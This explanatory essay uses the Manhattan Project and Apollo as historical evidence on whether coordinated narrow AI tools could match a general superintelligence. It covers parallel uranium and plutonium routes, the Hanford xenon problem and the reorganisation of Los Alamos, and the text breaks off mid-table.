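# The Manhattan Project, Apollo and other state megaprojects as evidence that coordinated specialists can reach large goals

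## The argument that coordinated specialists can do the work of a general intelligence

The Manhattan Project was the United States' secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, begun in 1942 for fear that Germany was building one. The Apollo programme landed American astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. Both were state megaprojects, in which a government chose one very large technical goal, funded it and brought in an enormous workforce, nearly all of whom knew only their own part of the work. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite the two programmes as evidence on whether a government could use many narrow AI systems, each better than any person at one kind of work, to get most of what it would get from a superintelligence, meaning a single AI system that outperforms people at practically everything. The government would combine the narrow systems much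 as it once combined engineers and chemists.

Eric Drexler, who wrote on AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the argument most clearly in AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of two years of his essays. "No single person understands everything, and no unified agent controls the whole," he writes, yet spacecraft built by people reach the Moon. On his account, institutions manage this by separating roles. Planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, and operating units carry out bounded tasks, each with its own scope and budget. Monitors report problems, and the planners revise. Drexler thinks AI systems could take up most of these roles. Several models would propose competing plans and criticise each other's, people would choose among the plans with help from AI advisers, and specialised systems would carry out the pieces under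 limits on their authority and resources. No component would need an open-ended goal. He thinks this removes much of the danger people associate with superintelligence, since a system that has to finish one assignment on time and within budget has little reason to gather power.

Drexler's remark about the Moon makes a claim about knowledge and a claim about control. The claim about knowledge is easy to support. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* reports that the vast majority of the project's workers did not know what it was for; one man who asked at his job interview what he would be working on was told only that it was secret. The claim about control needs more care, because General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project and NASA ran Apollo. In each case someone had the authority to decide how the parts fitted together, even if that person could not have designed most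 of them.

### Tools in place of a general system

A narrow AI tool is an AI system that is very capable in one domain and does not pursue goals of its own across domains. Examples are AlphaGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A tool portfolio is a set of such tools that one organisation holds and uses together.

In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for building AI tools instead of general AI. He sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability, and wants developers to avoid building any system that is high in all three. He uses the term Tool AI for systems that stay within this limit and under human control, including narrow tools, general systems of roughly human ability and passive systems that only answer questions. He thinks society would lose "surprisingly little"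 by stopping there. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4, a general language model, required, and the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers who could use better tools. He concedes that some cures would come later. He also expects engineers to combine AI tools and ordinary software into systems that are general and highly capable even though no component comes close to general intelligence, and cites Drexler, among others, for this idea.

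Whether Aguirre is right matters to governments. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) reports that a US congressional commission on China has urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Aguirre instead wants an "Apollo project" for controllable systems, with public money for security mechanisms built into chips, for mathematical proofs that an AI system has features such as a working off-switch, and for AI in science. A state that declines to build a superintelligence gives up little if a portfolio of tools can do most of what a superintelligence could, even when a rival continues to pursue one. Otherwise it gives up a lot, and a promise of restraint is hard to keep.

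### The premises

Some engineering terms make the argument easier to state, and building a house illustrates them. A specialist is a person, team, firm or AI system that is competent in one narrow part of a larger task, such as a bricklayer or a window-maker. Integration means making separately produced parts work together as one system, and the integrator is the person or body with authority over how they fit together, here the site manager. An interface is the agreed boundary between two parts, which fixes what each must supply to the other. The bricklayer leaves an opening of a certain width and height and the window-maker builds a frame to match, so neither has to learn the other's trade. If the window does not fit, both may have done competent work to the wrong measurements. Systems engineering is the practice of dividing a goal into requirements for parts, controlling the interfaces,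 and testing the assembled whole. A testable goal is one whose achievement people can check by an agreed, observable event. Keeping out the rain is a testable goal for a roof because people can check it on the first wet day, while the owners could disagree for years about whether the house is a good home.

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. A large goal divides into tasks that are narrow enough for specialists.
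2. An organisation can integrate the specialists' results into a working whole.
3. AI tools can fill the specialists' roles.
4. So a tool portfolio, suitably organised, can reach goals that none of its tools could reach alone.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defends premise 1 by observing that organisations already have superhuman competence. Adam Smith's pin-makers gained from dividing their labour, and a modern corporation could not function without doing so. Drexler says this works because knowledge comes in blocks that depend little on one another. Different people can learn organic chemistry and financial management at the same time, and there would be little gain from merging the daily work of the two. He adds that specialisation can arise even inside a single AI system. One translation model had a managing component that sent fragments of sentences to small "expert"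 networks, chosen from a pool of thousands. During training the experts came to specialise in different aspects of the text, though nobody had assigned those specialities. This is weaker support for a portfolio than it may seem, because one training process shaped the manager and the experts together, whereas a state that bought its tools from a dozen suppliers would have to make them work together itself.

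Premise 2 depends on what an integrator has to know. Drexler thinks that coordinating a task, such as developing and running a chemical plant, draws on knowledge that overlaps only a little with the knowledge of the people being coordinated. If so, the integrator is one more specialist, whose subject is how the parts fit together, and nobody has to understand the whole project. But an integrator may need to understand each part quite deeply to foresee how the parts will interfere with each other. The organisation would then need something close to a general intelligence at its centre, which human beings supplied in the historical programmes.

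Premise 3 is the most open to doubt, because the specialists of the 1940s and 1960s were people, who could notice and point out each other's mistakes, and AI tools may not combine as readily. Drexler does not need the premise to hold for narrow tools. In an essay on what he calls open agencies, in which separate AI systems propose, judge and carry out plans under human direction, he points out that these are roles, and that a large and arbitrarily capable model could fill any of them. The jobs he has in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, require many skills coordinated over time. A state that rules out general models and fills every role with a narrow tool is therefore assuming more than he does. Its choice is also more deliberate than it would have been in 2019, when Drexler could assume that AI systems were specialised. One language model can now translate, write code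 and answer medical questions, so a government that wants only narrow tools has to choose them over something more versatile.

The conclusion can be read modestly or ambitiously. On the modest reading, a portfolio of tools can reach some particular goal that no single tool can. Drexler's 2019 report goes much further. He pictures all possible tasks as a floor and each AI service as a tile that covers part of it. Services that develop new services can fill the gaps, though this takes time and computing. He concludes that a broad, integrated set of services that can extend itself in this way is general artificial intelligence, and that it differs from the usual picture chiefly in having no single agent in charge. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admiring guide from Strange Cities, calls the rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his outlook. That rejection is evident here,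 since he sees no reason why general ability should take the form of a mind.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo don't show that coordinated specialists can do the work of a general intelligence, because each reached a goal that its government had fixed in advance. To do that work, an organisation would also have to take on one new goal after another without years of rebuilding in between.

### Goals that need many skills and goals that people dispute

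The phrase "large goal" is also ambiguous. A goal can be large because reaching it takes many kinds of expertise, or because it is so broad or contested that competent people disagree about what would count as success. Evidence about the first kind of goal does not automatically apply to the second, and much of what a state might want from a superintelligence, such as security or prosperity, is at least partly disputed.

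*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, compares the two megaprojects with federal energy research. Some policymakers had cited the bomb and the Moon landing as precedents for a concentrated push on energy. The government had already been funding energy research since the oil crises of the 1970s, spending $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars. That is more than it spent on Apollo and over five times what it spent on the Manhattan Project, yet observers have generally considered the results less successful.

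Low annual funding may explain some of this, since energy research peaked at 0.1% of annual economic output (GDP), against 0.4% each for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. It cannot explain all of it, because energy research received about $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980, the same as Apollo's average. The Congressional Research Service puts more weight on goals and customers. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and Apollo had to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home. Energy research had at least three aims that did not always agree, which were a diversity of sources, commercial success and environmental protection. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the lunar spacecraft, whereas a new energy technology has to find private buyers. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who likewise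 say that neither project depended on many individuals and firms adopting its technologies. Because the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had both a clear goal and a single customer, these three cases cannot show which mattered more.

Apollo also shows that one programme can have both a goal that anyone can check and a goal whose success is a matter of opinion. Its official list began with landing Americans on the Moon and returning them safely, and went on to "preeminence in space for the United States". Apollo was manageable because an earlier political decision had turned a diffuse worry about Soviet dominance of space into one event that would either happen or not. Drexler's scheme leaves such decisions to people, with AI systems to clarify the trade-offs, so a state with an excellent portfolio of AI systems would still have to make them.

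### The size of the two programmes

Published workforce figures for the two programmes vary, mostly because they count different things. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data (2013), writes that the Manhattan Project grew from nothing to a peak of 125,310 active employees in 22 months. Assuming that about 17% of the workforce turned over each month, he estimates that around 485,000 people worked on the wartime bombs. For Apollo, Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019) gives 400,000 people but doesn't specify whether they all worked at once, so it is unclear which of Wellerstein's numbers to compare it with.

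Estimates of Apollo's cost depend on which expenses they include. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion. The Congressional Research Service, following NASA, gives $19.4 billion, close to the Society's $20.6 billion for direct project costs, which excludes ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Conversions to present-day money also vary. The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* uses an index that NASA keeps for aerospace projects, while the Veterans Breakfast Club, a non-profit that collects veterans' stories, gives a range of $30–50 billion for the Manhattan Project depending on the method. The figures in 2008 dollars are probably the fairest for comparing the programmes, because they come from one body.

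| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of funding | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | Congressional Research Service |
| Approval to first success | January 1942 to July 1945 | 1961 to July 1969 | Congressional Research Service |
| Workforce | 125,310 at the peak, June 1944 | About 400,000 (may not be a peak) | Restricted Data; Fox Business |
| Cost in the money of the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion | Congressional Research Service; The Planetary Society |
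| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion (from the $19.4 billion total) | Congressional Research Service |
| Cost in recent dollars | $30–50 billion | $309 billion | Veterans Breakfast Club; The Planetary Society |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% for Apollo alone; 0.8% for all of NASA | Congressional Research Service; Berg and Ho |

The two GDP shares for Apollo differ partly because the 0.4% figure leaves out the rest of NASA. The Congressional Research Service counted $3.0 billion for Apollo out of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, so including the whole agency would raise the share to about 0.6%. The remaining gap presumably comes from different budget figures.

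Even by the lower numbers these were huge commitments, and the Manhattan Project's planners underestimated theirs. An early estimate was about $148 million, roughly a fifteenth of the final bill. Most of the money went on construction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the sites that made the bomb's nuclear material accounted for around 80% of the spending, and Los Alamos, the scientific hub, for only 4%. This matters for premise 3 because most of the specialists in the Manhattan Project were construction workers and plant operators, and an AI tool that designs or calculates would not have replaced them.

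Four questions about each programme bear on the argument's premises more directly than the programme's size does. The first is who integrated the parts, and how much that person or body had to understand. The second is how people found errors, especially those that appear only when two parts meet. The third is whether the pace was set by thinking, which better tools might speed up, or by construction and testing, which they might not. The fourth is what failed. The Moon landing is often cited partly because it worked, but a programme that had able specialists and still missed its goal may be better evidence of what integration takes.

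## The Manhattan Project's factories: several routes pursued at once

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on factories for the bomb's explosive material, and when it began nobody knew how to make that material in useful amounts. Two substances looked suitable. One was uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. It is very hard to separate from the common form, uranium-238, because the two are chemically identical and differ in mass by only a little over 1%. The other was plutonium, which had to be made in a nuclear reactor. Chemists can separate it from uranium because it is a different element, but in 1942 they had only microscopic amounts to study. The project's leaders responded with parallel approaches, pursuing several routes at the same time because nobody could tell in advance which would work.

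### Who decided what

For much of 1942, no single person coordinated the whole programme. Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, oversaw the scientists, while the Army's Corps of Engineers handled construction. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project 2010*, coordination suffered because nobody could settle disagreements between the two. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. In September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, and he secured the site within two days.

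Groves answered to a new Military Policy Committee. The Secretary of War had proposed seven or nine members, according to doc.surf's *Military Policy Committee*, but Groves wanted three because he could keep three people well informed. The committee ended up with three members.

| Level | Who | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Top Policy Group | The Vice President, the Secretary of War, the Army Chief of Staff, Bush and his colleague James Conant | Broad policy, subject to President Roosevelt's approval |
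| Military Policy Committee | One member each for the Army, the Navy and Bush's office | Which production routes to build and which to cancel |
| Groves | | Sites, contractors, deadlines and the role of each plant |
| District engineer | Colonel Marshall, later Colonel Kenneth Nichols | Daily running of the sites, and eventually the flow of material between plants |
| Industrial contractors | DuPont, Stone & Webster, Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide and others | Detailed design, construction and operation |

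Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), a blog post, quotes a passage of Groves's memoir in which he writes that the command channels changed as the project grew but always kept authority and responsibility together. For example, DuPont asked for full charge of the plutonium project in Tennessee, and Groves agreed. The physicists at the University of Chicago, who had invented the reactor, complained that their laboratory was turning into a subsidiary of DuPont, but they could still win an argument. In February 1943 Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated DuPont's planning with theirs, gave up the company's helium-cooled reactor design for their water-cooled one. He had doubts about both, but he feared that the helium design would leak and that its compressors would arrive late.

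### Choosing the routes

Scientists had identified seven methods of separating uranium isotopes by 1941, according to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011). By May 1942 a committee of scientists was considering three of them, along with plutonium. The electromagnetic method sends a beam of uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more. Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium as a gas through a series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through more readily. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules drift outwards.

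The committee could not decide which of the four routes was best, so it recommended taking all of them to the pilot stage and on to full production planning. Conant had warned Bush that if they dropped any of the methods, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

The rankings kept changing, which suggests he was right to distrust them. In 1941 a British committee endorsed gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other methods, including plutonium. By December of that year the Americans rated gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge highest, according to *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011). By November 1942 they had cancelled the centrifuge and ranked gaseous diffusion below the electromagnetic method. Within weeks a review committee under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology moved gaseous diffusion back to first place.

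Another reason to keep several routes open was that Groves did not know how much material he needed. In October 1942 he asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate of the material for one bomb was. He expected an error of 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it was right to within a factor of ten. He later compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for between ten and a thousand guests.

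On 12 November the Military Policy Committee cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing because of vibration, and sent the other three routes straight to full scale. It skipped the pilot plants, small working versions that engineers normally build to find faults before they commit to a factory. DuPont's managers told Groves that plutonium might be available in quantity by 1945 at best, and thought the chances were low. On 1 December he instructed the company to begin design and construction, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved the whole plan on 28 December.

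The missing stage caused problems at Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. When operators started its first section in the autumn of 1943, vacuum tanks leaked, the magnets pulled the tanks out of line, and welds failed. Worst of all, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves arrived on 15 December and shut the section down so that the coils could go back to their manufacturer. The first four sections did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

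On the plutonium side, DuPont did build a small reactor and chemical plant at Oak Ridge, even though the committee had been willing to do without one. Staff there found that the chemical process planned for the full-size works at Hanford, in Washington state, was unsuitable for one step, and Hanford's designers switched to another process for that step. Pilot plants are meant to find faults like Y-12's leaking tanks and dirty oil, but this single comparison between two very different technologies doesn't prove that a pilot plant would have saved Y-12 its four months.

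Skipping the stage also fits poorly with how managers now run projects. *Lost Roots*, an article by Lenfle and Christoph Loch quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management*, reports that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear what Groves did, although their profession often claims the Manhattan Project as its origin.

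### When parallel approaches pay

Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, define a parallel strategy as pursuing two or more approaches to a single task at once, when success with any one of them would be enough. In a sequential strategy, managers instead back the approach that looks best and turn to another only if it fails.

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, worked out the reasoning for such parallel efforts. Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that early estimates of a design's prospects are unreliable but early work on it is fairly cheap, so managers should start several designs and drop some as they learn more. He thought this was most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype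 costs little compared with the whole system. The atomic bomb was one of his examples.

Scherer works through a numerical example from Nelson. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which tests show whether the design is good or poor. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is only 36%, and the expected total falls to $88 million and 50.8 months. A third prototype saves about four more months but raises the expected cost to nearly $91 million. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the Air Force $1 million, which makes three the best number.

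Scherer objects that Nelson considered only starting every prototype at once. The Air Force could also build one, scrap it if it is poor, and try again, up to three times. That would cost $80.4 million on average and take 65.7 months, which is cheaper and slower than any of the parallel options. Parallel approaches therefore usually save time, and the right number of them depends on what the time is worth. American leaders feared that Germany was ahead of them, so they valued each month very highly. Groves's rule, as Lenfle quotes it, was that if one method was good and another was promising, the project should build both.

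The Manhattan Project is an odd illustration of Nelson's theory, however, because it did not quite follow his advice. In his theory, managers drop the weaker designs while work on them is still cheap. Groves carried three routes into full-scale construction, the expensive stage, and without pilot plants he had less chance to learn which ones to drop.

The case for several routes also depends on whether they would fail for the same reasons. Suppose each route has a 40% chance of success (an invented figure). If the routes are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes no other more likely to fail, the chance that all *n* fail is 0.6ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. For three routes, that is about 78%.

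Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a problem that would defeat every route, such as a bomb needing far more material than any plant could make. If each route has a 50% chance of success without that problem, its overall chance is still 40%. The chance that at least one of three succeeds is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.5³), or 70%, and no number of routes can raise it above 80%. If the shared problem has a 50% chance and each route has an 80% chance without it, using three routes instead of one raises the chance of success only from 40% to about 50%.

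| Number of routes | Independent | 20% chance of a common problem | 50% chance of a common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 87% | 75% | 50% |

Even when the routes are independent, each new one adds less than the one before. According to Lenfle, the RAND researchers found that the benefit of adding routes drops off rapidly after three or four.

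Plutonium was valuable as a backup because its difficulties were different from uranium's. Lenfle quotes the historian Lillian Hoddeson and her colleagues, who note that scientists understood uranium-235 fairly well but found it hard to separate, whereas plutonium was easy to separate but almost unknown. The uranium plants shared more of their difficulties. They competed for the same skilled workers, and they all faced a setback in July 1943, when Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated.

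### How the rival plants became one

By the spring of 1944 none of the uranium plants was working as intended. Y-12 was producing too little, and the builders of K-25, the half-mile-long gaseous diffusion plant, still had no barrier good enough to put in it. Because no route was succeeding by itself, Groves combined them.

The original plan was for K-25 to enrich uranium all the way, but its upper stages were proving especially troublesome. In the late summer of 1943, the project dropped them and gave K-25 the smaller job of supplying partly enriched uranium to Y-12.

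The second step came from outside the project. In 1944 Oppenheimer told Groves about Philip Abelson, a physicist who was enriching uranium for the Navy by thermal diffusion, a method that uses the temperature difference between two pipes, one inside the other. Government scientists had rejected this method in 1940, and Bush and Conant had judged it too slow in 1942. It was still too slow to make bomb material by itself, but Oppenheimer suggested using its slightly enriched product as feed for Y-12. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant, S-50, with 2,142 separation columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's plant. S-50 could start quickly partly because it drew its steam from K-25's nearly finished power station.

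Nichols then coordinated a complicated schedule for moving uranium between the three plants. Early in 1945 the committee in charge of production concluded that the best order was from S-50 to K-25 to Y-12, and K-25's performance in April confirmed it.

Lenfle's main finding, drawn from this episode, is that the Manhattan Project's managers also combined options, moved people and money between them, and added one they had earlier rejected. Writers on parallel approaches since Nelson had mostly assumed that managers begin with a fixed list of options and end by choosing one. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* distinguishes running independent trials and picking the best afterwards from adjusting a plan as new information arrives. Groves began with something like the first strategy and ended up using both.

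Lenfle presents the linking as a response to a crisis in the summer of 1944. The official history puts the decision to feed Y-12 from K-25 about a year earlier, so the change was probably more gradual than he suggests. He also says that the plants could be combined without modifying production, because they all made the same thing at different levels of enrichment. In the previous section's terms, they had a very simple interface. This seems mostly right, and it explains why the plutonium plant could not join the chain. But linking the plants still took a lot of work. K-25's output was so weakly enriched that it had to go through Y-12's first stage as well as its second, and engineers had to redesign tanks, doors and liners there to take it.

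### The shutdown at Hanford

The plutonium route ran into its own unexpected problem at Hanford. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactors, puts the design power of Hanford's first reactor at nearly a hundred times that of the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, previously the most powerful. Operators started the Hanford reactor on the night of 26 September 1944. After about three hours its power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th it had stopped. By the next morning the chain reaction had restarted, and the power climbed to the previous day's level before falling again.

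Greenewalt plotted the decline on logarithmic paper and saw a straight line, which he took as a sign of radioactive decay. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, the physicist John Wheeler built on this by proposing that the reactor was producing radioactive iodine, which decayed into xenon, and that the xenon was absorbing the neutrons needed to sustain the chain reaction. Fermi's calculations confirmed it. The xenon also explained the restarts, because it decays once the reactor stops making it. Fermi also worked out that the operators could overcome the effect by loading more fuel to make the reactor more reactive.

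Wheeler had warned of something like this, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. But the effect was too small to notice at lower power, and the Oak Ridge reactor had run for ten months without anyone detecting it. A pilot plant is good at exposing bad welds and unsuitable chemistry, but it can miss a problem that depends on scale.

The reactor had room for the extra fuel only because DuPont's engineers had been cautious. It had 2,004 tubes for fuel, about a third more than the 1,500 in use at the start. Some scientists had objected to the additional tubes as excessive. Accounts differ over who deserves credit for them. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start-up* names an engineer called Worthington, who was following normal practice in chemical engineering, while the Los Alamos Daily Post names George Graves, who wanted space for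 more fuel in an emergency. If Physics Today is right, the engineers didn't need to know anything about xenon, because their habit of building plants bigger than the calculations required protected them against a problem outside their field.

They were also lucky, because the margin was only just large enough. Physics Today reports that the reactor settled at a steady power with around 1,950 of its 2,004 tubes in use. If the xenon had been somewhat more of a problem, the reactor would have been useless. The repair still took months, because workers had to connect the spare tubes to the cooling system before loading them. The American Physical Society dates the first operation with all the tubes to 28 December, and the reactor did not reach its full design power until February 1945.

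### What the integrators had to know

Groves's work gives some support to Drexler's view that an integrator can be one more specialist. Groves was a construction engineer who could not have designed a reactor or a diffusion barrier. Most of his decisions about the production routes depended on what each plant consumed and produced, when it would be running, and how far he could trust the estimates.

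Judging the estimates was probably the hardest part, because the people who understood a route best were also its advocates. Ernest Lawrence, the physicist behind the electromagnetic method, kept pressing Groves to make Y-12 bigger. Groves could not check the physics himself, so he sent reviewers. The Lewis committee, made up of Lewis and three DuPont representatives, visited the rival laboratories in New York, Chicago and Berkeley in two weeks and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. Conant disagreed because he thought the method was the only one that might yield a uranium bomb in 1944, and the two sides compromised on the size. Y-12's later troubles support some of the committee's doubts, but without Y-12 nothing could have turned the other plants' output into bomb material in time.

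Other decisions needed a deeper understanding of the parts. Seeing that thermal diffusion was useful required knowing what the Navy's process could do and what Y-12 was short of. Groves was not up to date on the Navy's work, which Roosevelt had kept out of the project, and Oppenheimer made the connection. Diagnosing the problem at Hanford required some of the best nuclear physicists in the world. Lenfle concludes that such a project needs somebody who has the power to stop, combine or add routes and who understands how they relate to one another. He names Groves and Oppenheimer as among the few people with this overall view. The project needed both men, and they relied on experts who could explain what had gone wrong inside a particular plant.

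Pursuing several routes at once was expensive. Scherer counts five initial routes, where the official history counts four, and says that in May 1942 planners expected each to cost about $100 million. K-25 alone cost $500 million, nearly a quarter of the project's $2.2 billion. The centrifuge work produced nothing useful during the war, although Scherer notes that poorer countries later preferred that method for enriching uranium. The helium-cooled reactor never got beyond a design. Oppenheimer had suggested S-50 as a stopgap to supply feed for Y-12 until K-25 was ready. Once gaseous diffusion worked well, it could do all the enrichment, and the government closed S-50 and most of Y-12 soon after the war. In the spring of 1945 Y-12 had needed almost 22,000 workers, and its magnets contained nearly 15,000 tons of silver, which the Army had borrowed from the Treasury because copper was scarce.

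## Los Alamos: secrecy, open discussion and the reorganisation of 1944

The factories made the explosive material, and Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, had to turn it into a bomb. Oppenheimer moved to the area in March 1943 and planned for about a hundred scientists. The uranium plants had only a simple interface between them, but at Los Alamos physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers were designing parts of a single object that nobody had built before, and a change to one part could spoil another. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, write that nobody could anticipate many of the problems until the work was well under way. David Hawkins, who wrote the volume on the war years, was an administrator at the laboratory, so his account is well informed but not independent.

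### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

Groves protected secrecy throughout the Manhattan Project by compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information the job required. Scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew about their own research but not each other's, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. The Nuclear Museum describes him as the only person who knew about the entire project. He thought the rule made people efficient as well as discreet, and wrote in his memoir that it kept them at their own jobs. Goldberg (1995) adds in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical components, which may be why he saw little need to tell them about the rest.

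Many of the scientists had experienced compartmentalisation in other war research and thought it harmful. They also had the recent example of 1942, when nine universities and institutes shared the work on the bomb's physics under a loose set of contracts. Hawkins and colleagues report that even basic measurements suffered because no organisation brought this work together in one place.

Groves wanted to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he backed down because many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected, though he reserved the right to impose the plan later. He and Oppenheimer agreed to allow free discussion inside the laboratory and impose unusually strict controls around it. Residents lived behind guarded fences, censors read their letters, and security officers limited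 where they could travel. Oppenheimer, a civilian, was responsible for security policy among the scientists, so the military could not control what they told each other.

Edward Condon, the deputy director, thought this did not go far enough. He resigned on 26 April 1943, as the historian Robert Seidel recounts in *Here's your damned organization chart*. Condon objected to the limits on the laboratory's contact with other sites, and told Oppenheimer that compartmentalisation meant doing "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back".

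Events over the following months supported his view. Los Alamos needed to know when the factories would deliver material, in what form, and with what impurities, which is what an interface is supposed to specify. But Groves's rules for contact with the Chicago laboratory forbade any exchange about production amounts, apart from time estimates sent to three people at Los Alamos. The estimates that arrived in the first summer were vague and contradictory, and the leaders at Los Alamos said they could not draw up a sensible schedule. Groves's office did not let Oppenheimer visit the Oak Ridge plants until November.

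Inside the laboratory, information moved much more easily. A governing board of division heads and the main administrators heard the latest nuclear measurements and used them to set requirements for the engineers and metallurgists. But Hawkins and colleagues estimate that for the first eight months the board spent two-thirds of its time on matters such as housing, transport and pay, including one request for a pickup truck. A larger coordinating council kept the leaders of the individual research groups informed.

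The most contentious arrangement was the colloquium, a weekly meeting at which scientists discussed the laboratory's work. Anyone who went regularly would have a fairly complete picture of the effort, which Groves considered a serious risk. Oppenheimer replied that the meeting raised morale, and that people who understood the work would also understand why they had to keep it secret. Groves allowed it on the condition that technicians stayed away. He also banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from other sites. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the colloquium was hard to justify on narrowly technical grounds, and say its main value was giving people a sense of common responsibility.

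### The plutonium gun fails

The laboratory had planned to use a gun in both its uranium and its plutonium bombs, firing one piece of the metal into another to form a mass that would sustain a chain reaction. In the summer of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group finished measuring plutonium from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge. This plutonium contained a form of the element that would start the reaction while the pieces were still coming together and ruin the bomb. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this could happen with plutonium made in a reactor. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, dates the decision to stop work on the plutonium gun to 17 July.

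This put the entire Hanford works at risk two months before its first reactor started. The Department of Energy reports that the uranium gun still looked likely to be ready by 1 August 1945, but the project could expect only one or two more such bombs by the end of that year. To use Hanford's plutonium, Los Alamos would have to master implosion, in which explosives around the plutonium squeeze it inward.

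Some work on implosion had already begun alongside the gun, though it was much less developed. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had started small experiments in 1943, and the mathematician John von Neumann's ideas had raised interest in the method late that year. According to *Experimenting in the Unknown*, Gillier's summary of a study he wrote with Lenfle, there was no theory of how an implosion weapon would work, so the early experimenters tried things to see what happened. Their results suggested hypotheses, which led to new tests.

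Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory almost at once. The Department of Energy dates his order to July and Hawkins and colleagues date the change to August, so the reorganisation took a few weeks at most. He created two divisions devoted to implosion, one under Robert Bacher to study the physics and one under George Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives. The theorists, the chemists and the remaining experimental physicists now served the implosion programme. The theoretical division assigned its members to experimental groups, whose meetings they attended.

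In the 1944 reorganisation, Oppenheimer put the people with the most relevant skills into divisions defined by the task that was then most urgent. This was not a complete change from academic disciplines to a single problem. Seidel says that the original research divisions followed traditional disciplines, but Hawkins and colleagues say that, from the start, the laboratory had been organised around the problem of making guns. Both are partly true. An ordnance division had always worked on the gun, and the theoretical division and the chemistry and metallurgy division survived the change.

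Oppenheimer also replaced the overloaded governing board with an administrative board and a technical board. Within months the technical board was struggling too, and it stopped meeting as committees with narrower jobs took over. One of these, the Cowpuncher Committee, was formed in March 1945 to "ride herd on" implosion. Twice a month it published a report on each group's experiments, the workload of the machine shops and the progress of orders.

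The new divisions deliberately had overlapping responsibilities. They shared equipment and sometimes staff, and the ordnance division had to check with both implosion divisions before changing a part to make it easier to manufacture. Coordination was harder with people who worked elsewhere. In late 1944 Oppenheimer brought in a rocket group at the California Institute of Technology to help with engineering, and by the following spring the two sides agreed that neither properly understood what the other was responsible for. They set up a liaison office at Los Alamos, a teletype link and eventually regular flights.

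### Who changed jobs

The American Institute of Physics reference page *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists the group leaders before and after August 1944. Many of them had new work afterwards.

| Specialist | Work before the change | Work after it |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bacher | Head of experimental physics | Head of the division studying implosion |
| George Kistiakowsky | Deputy head of ordnance, for implosion | Head of the explosives division |
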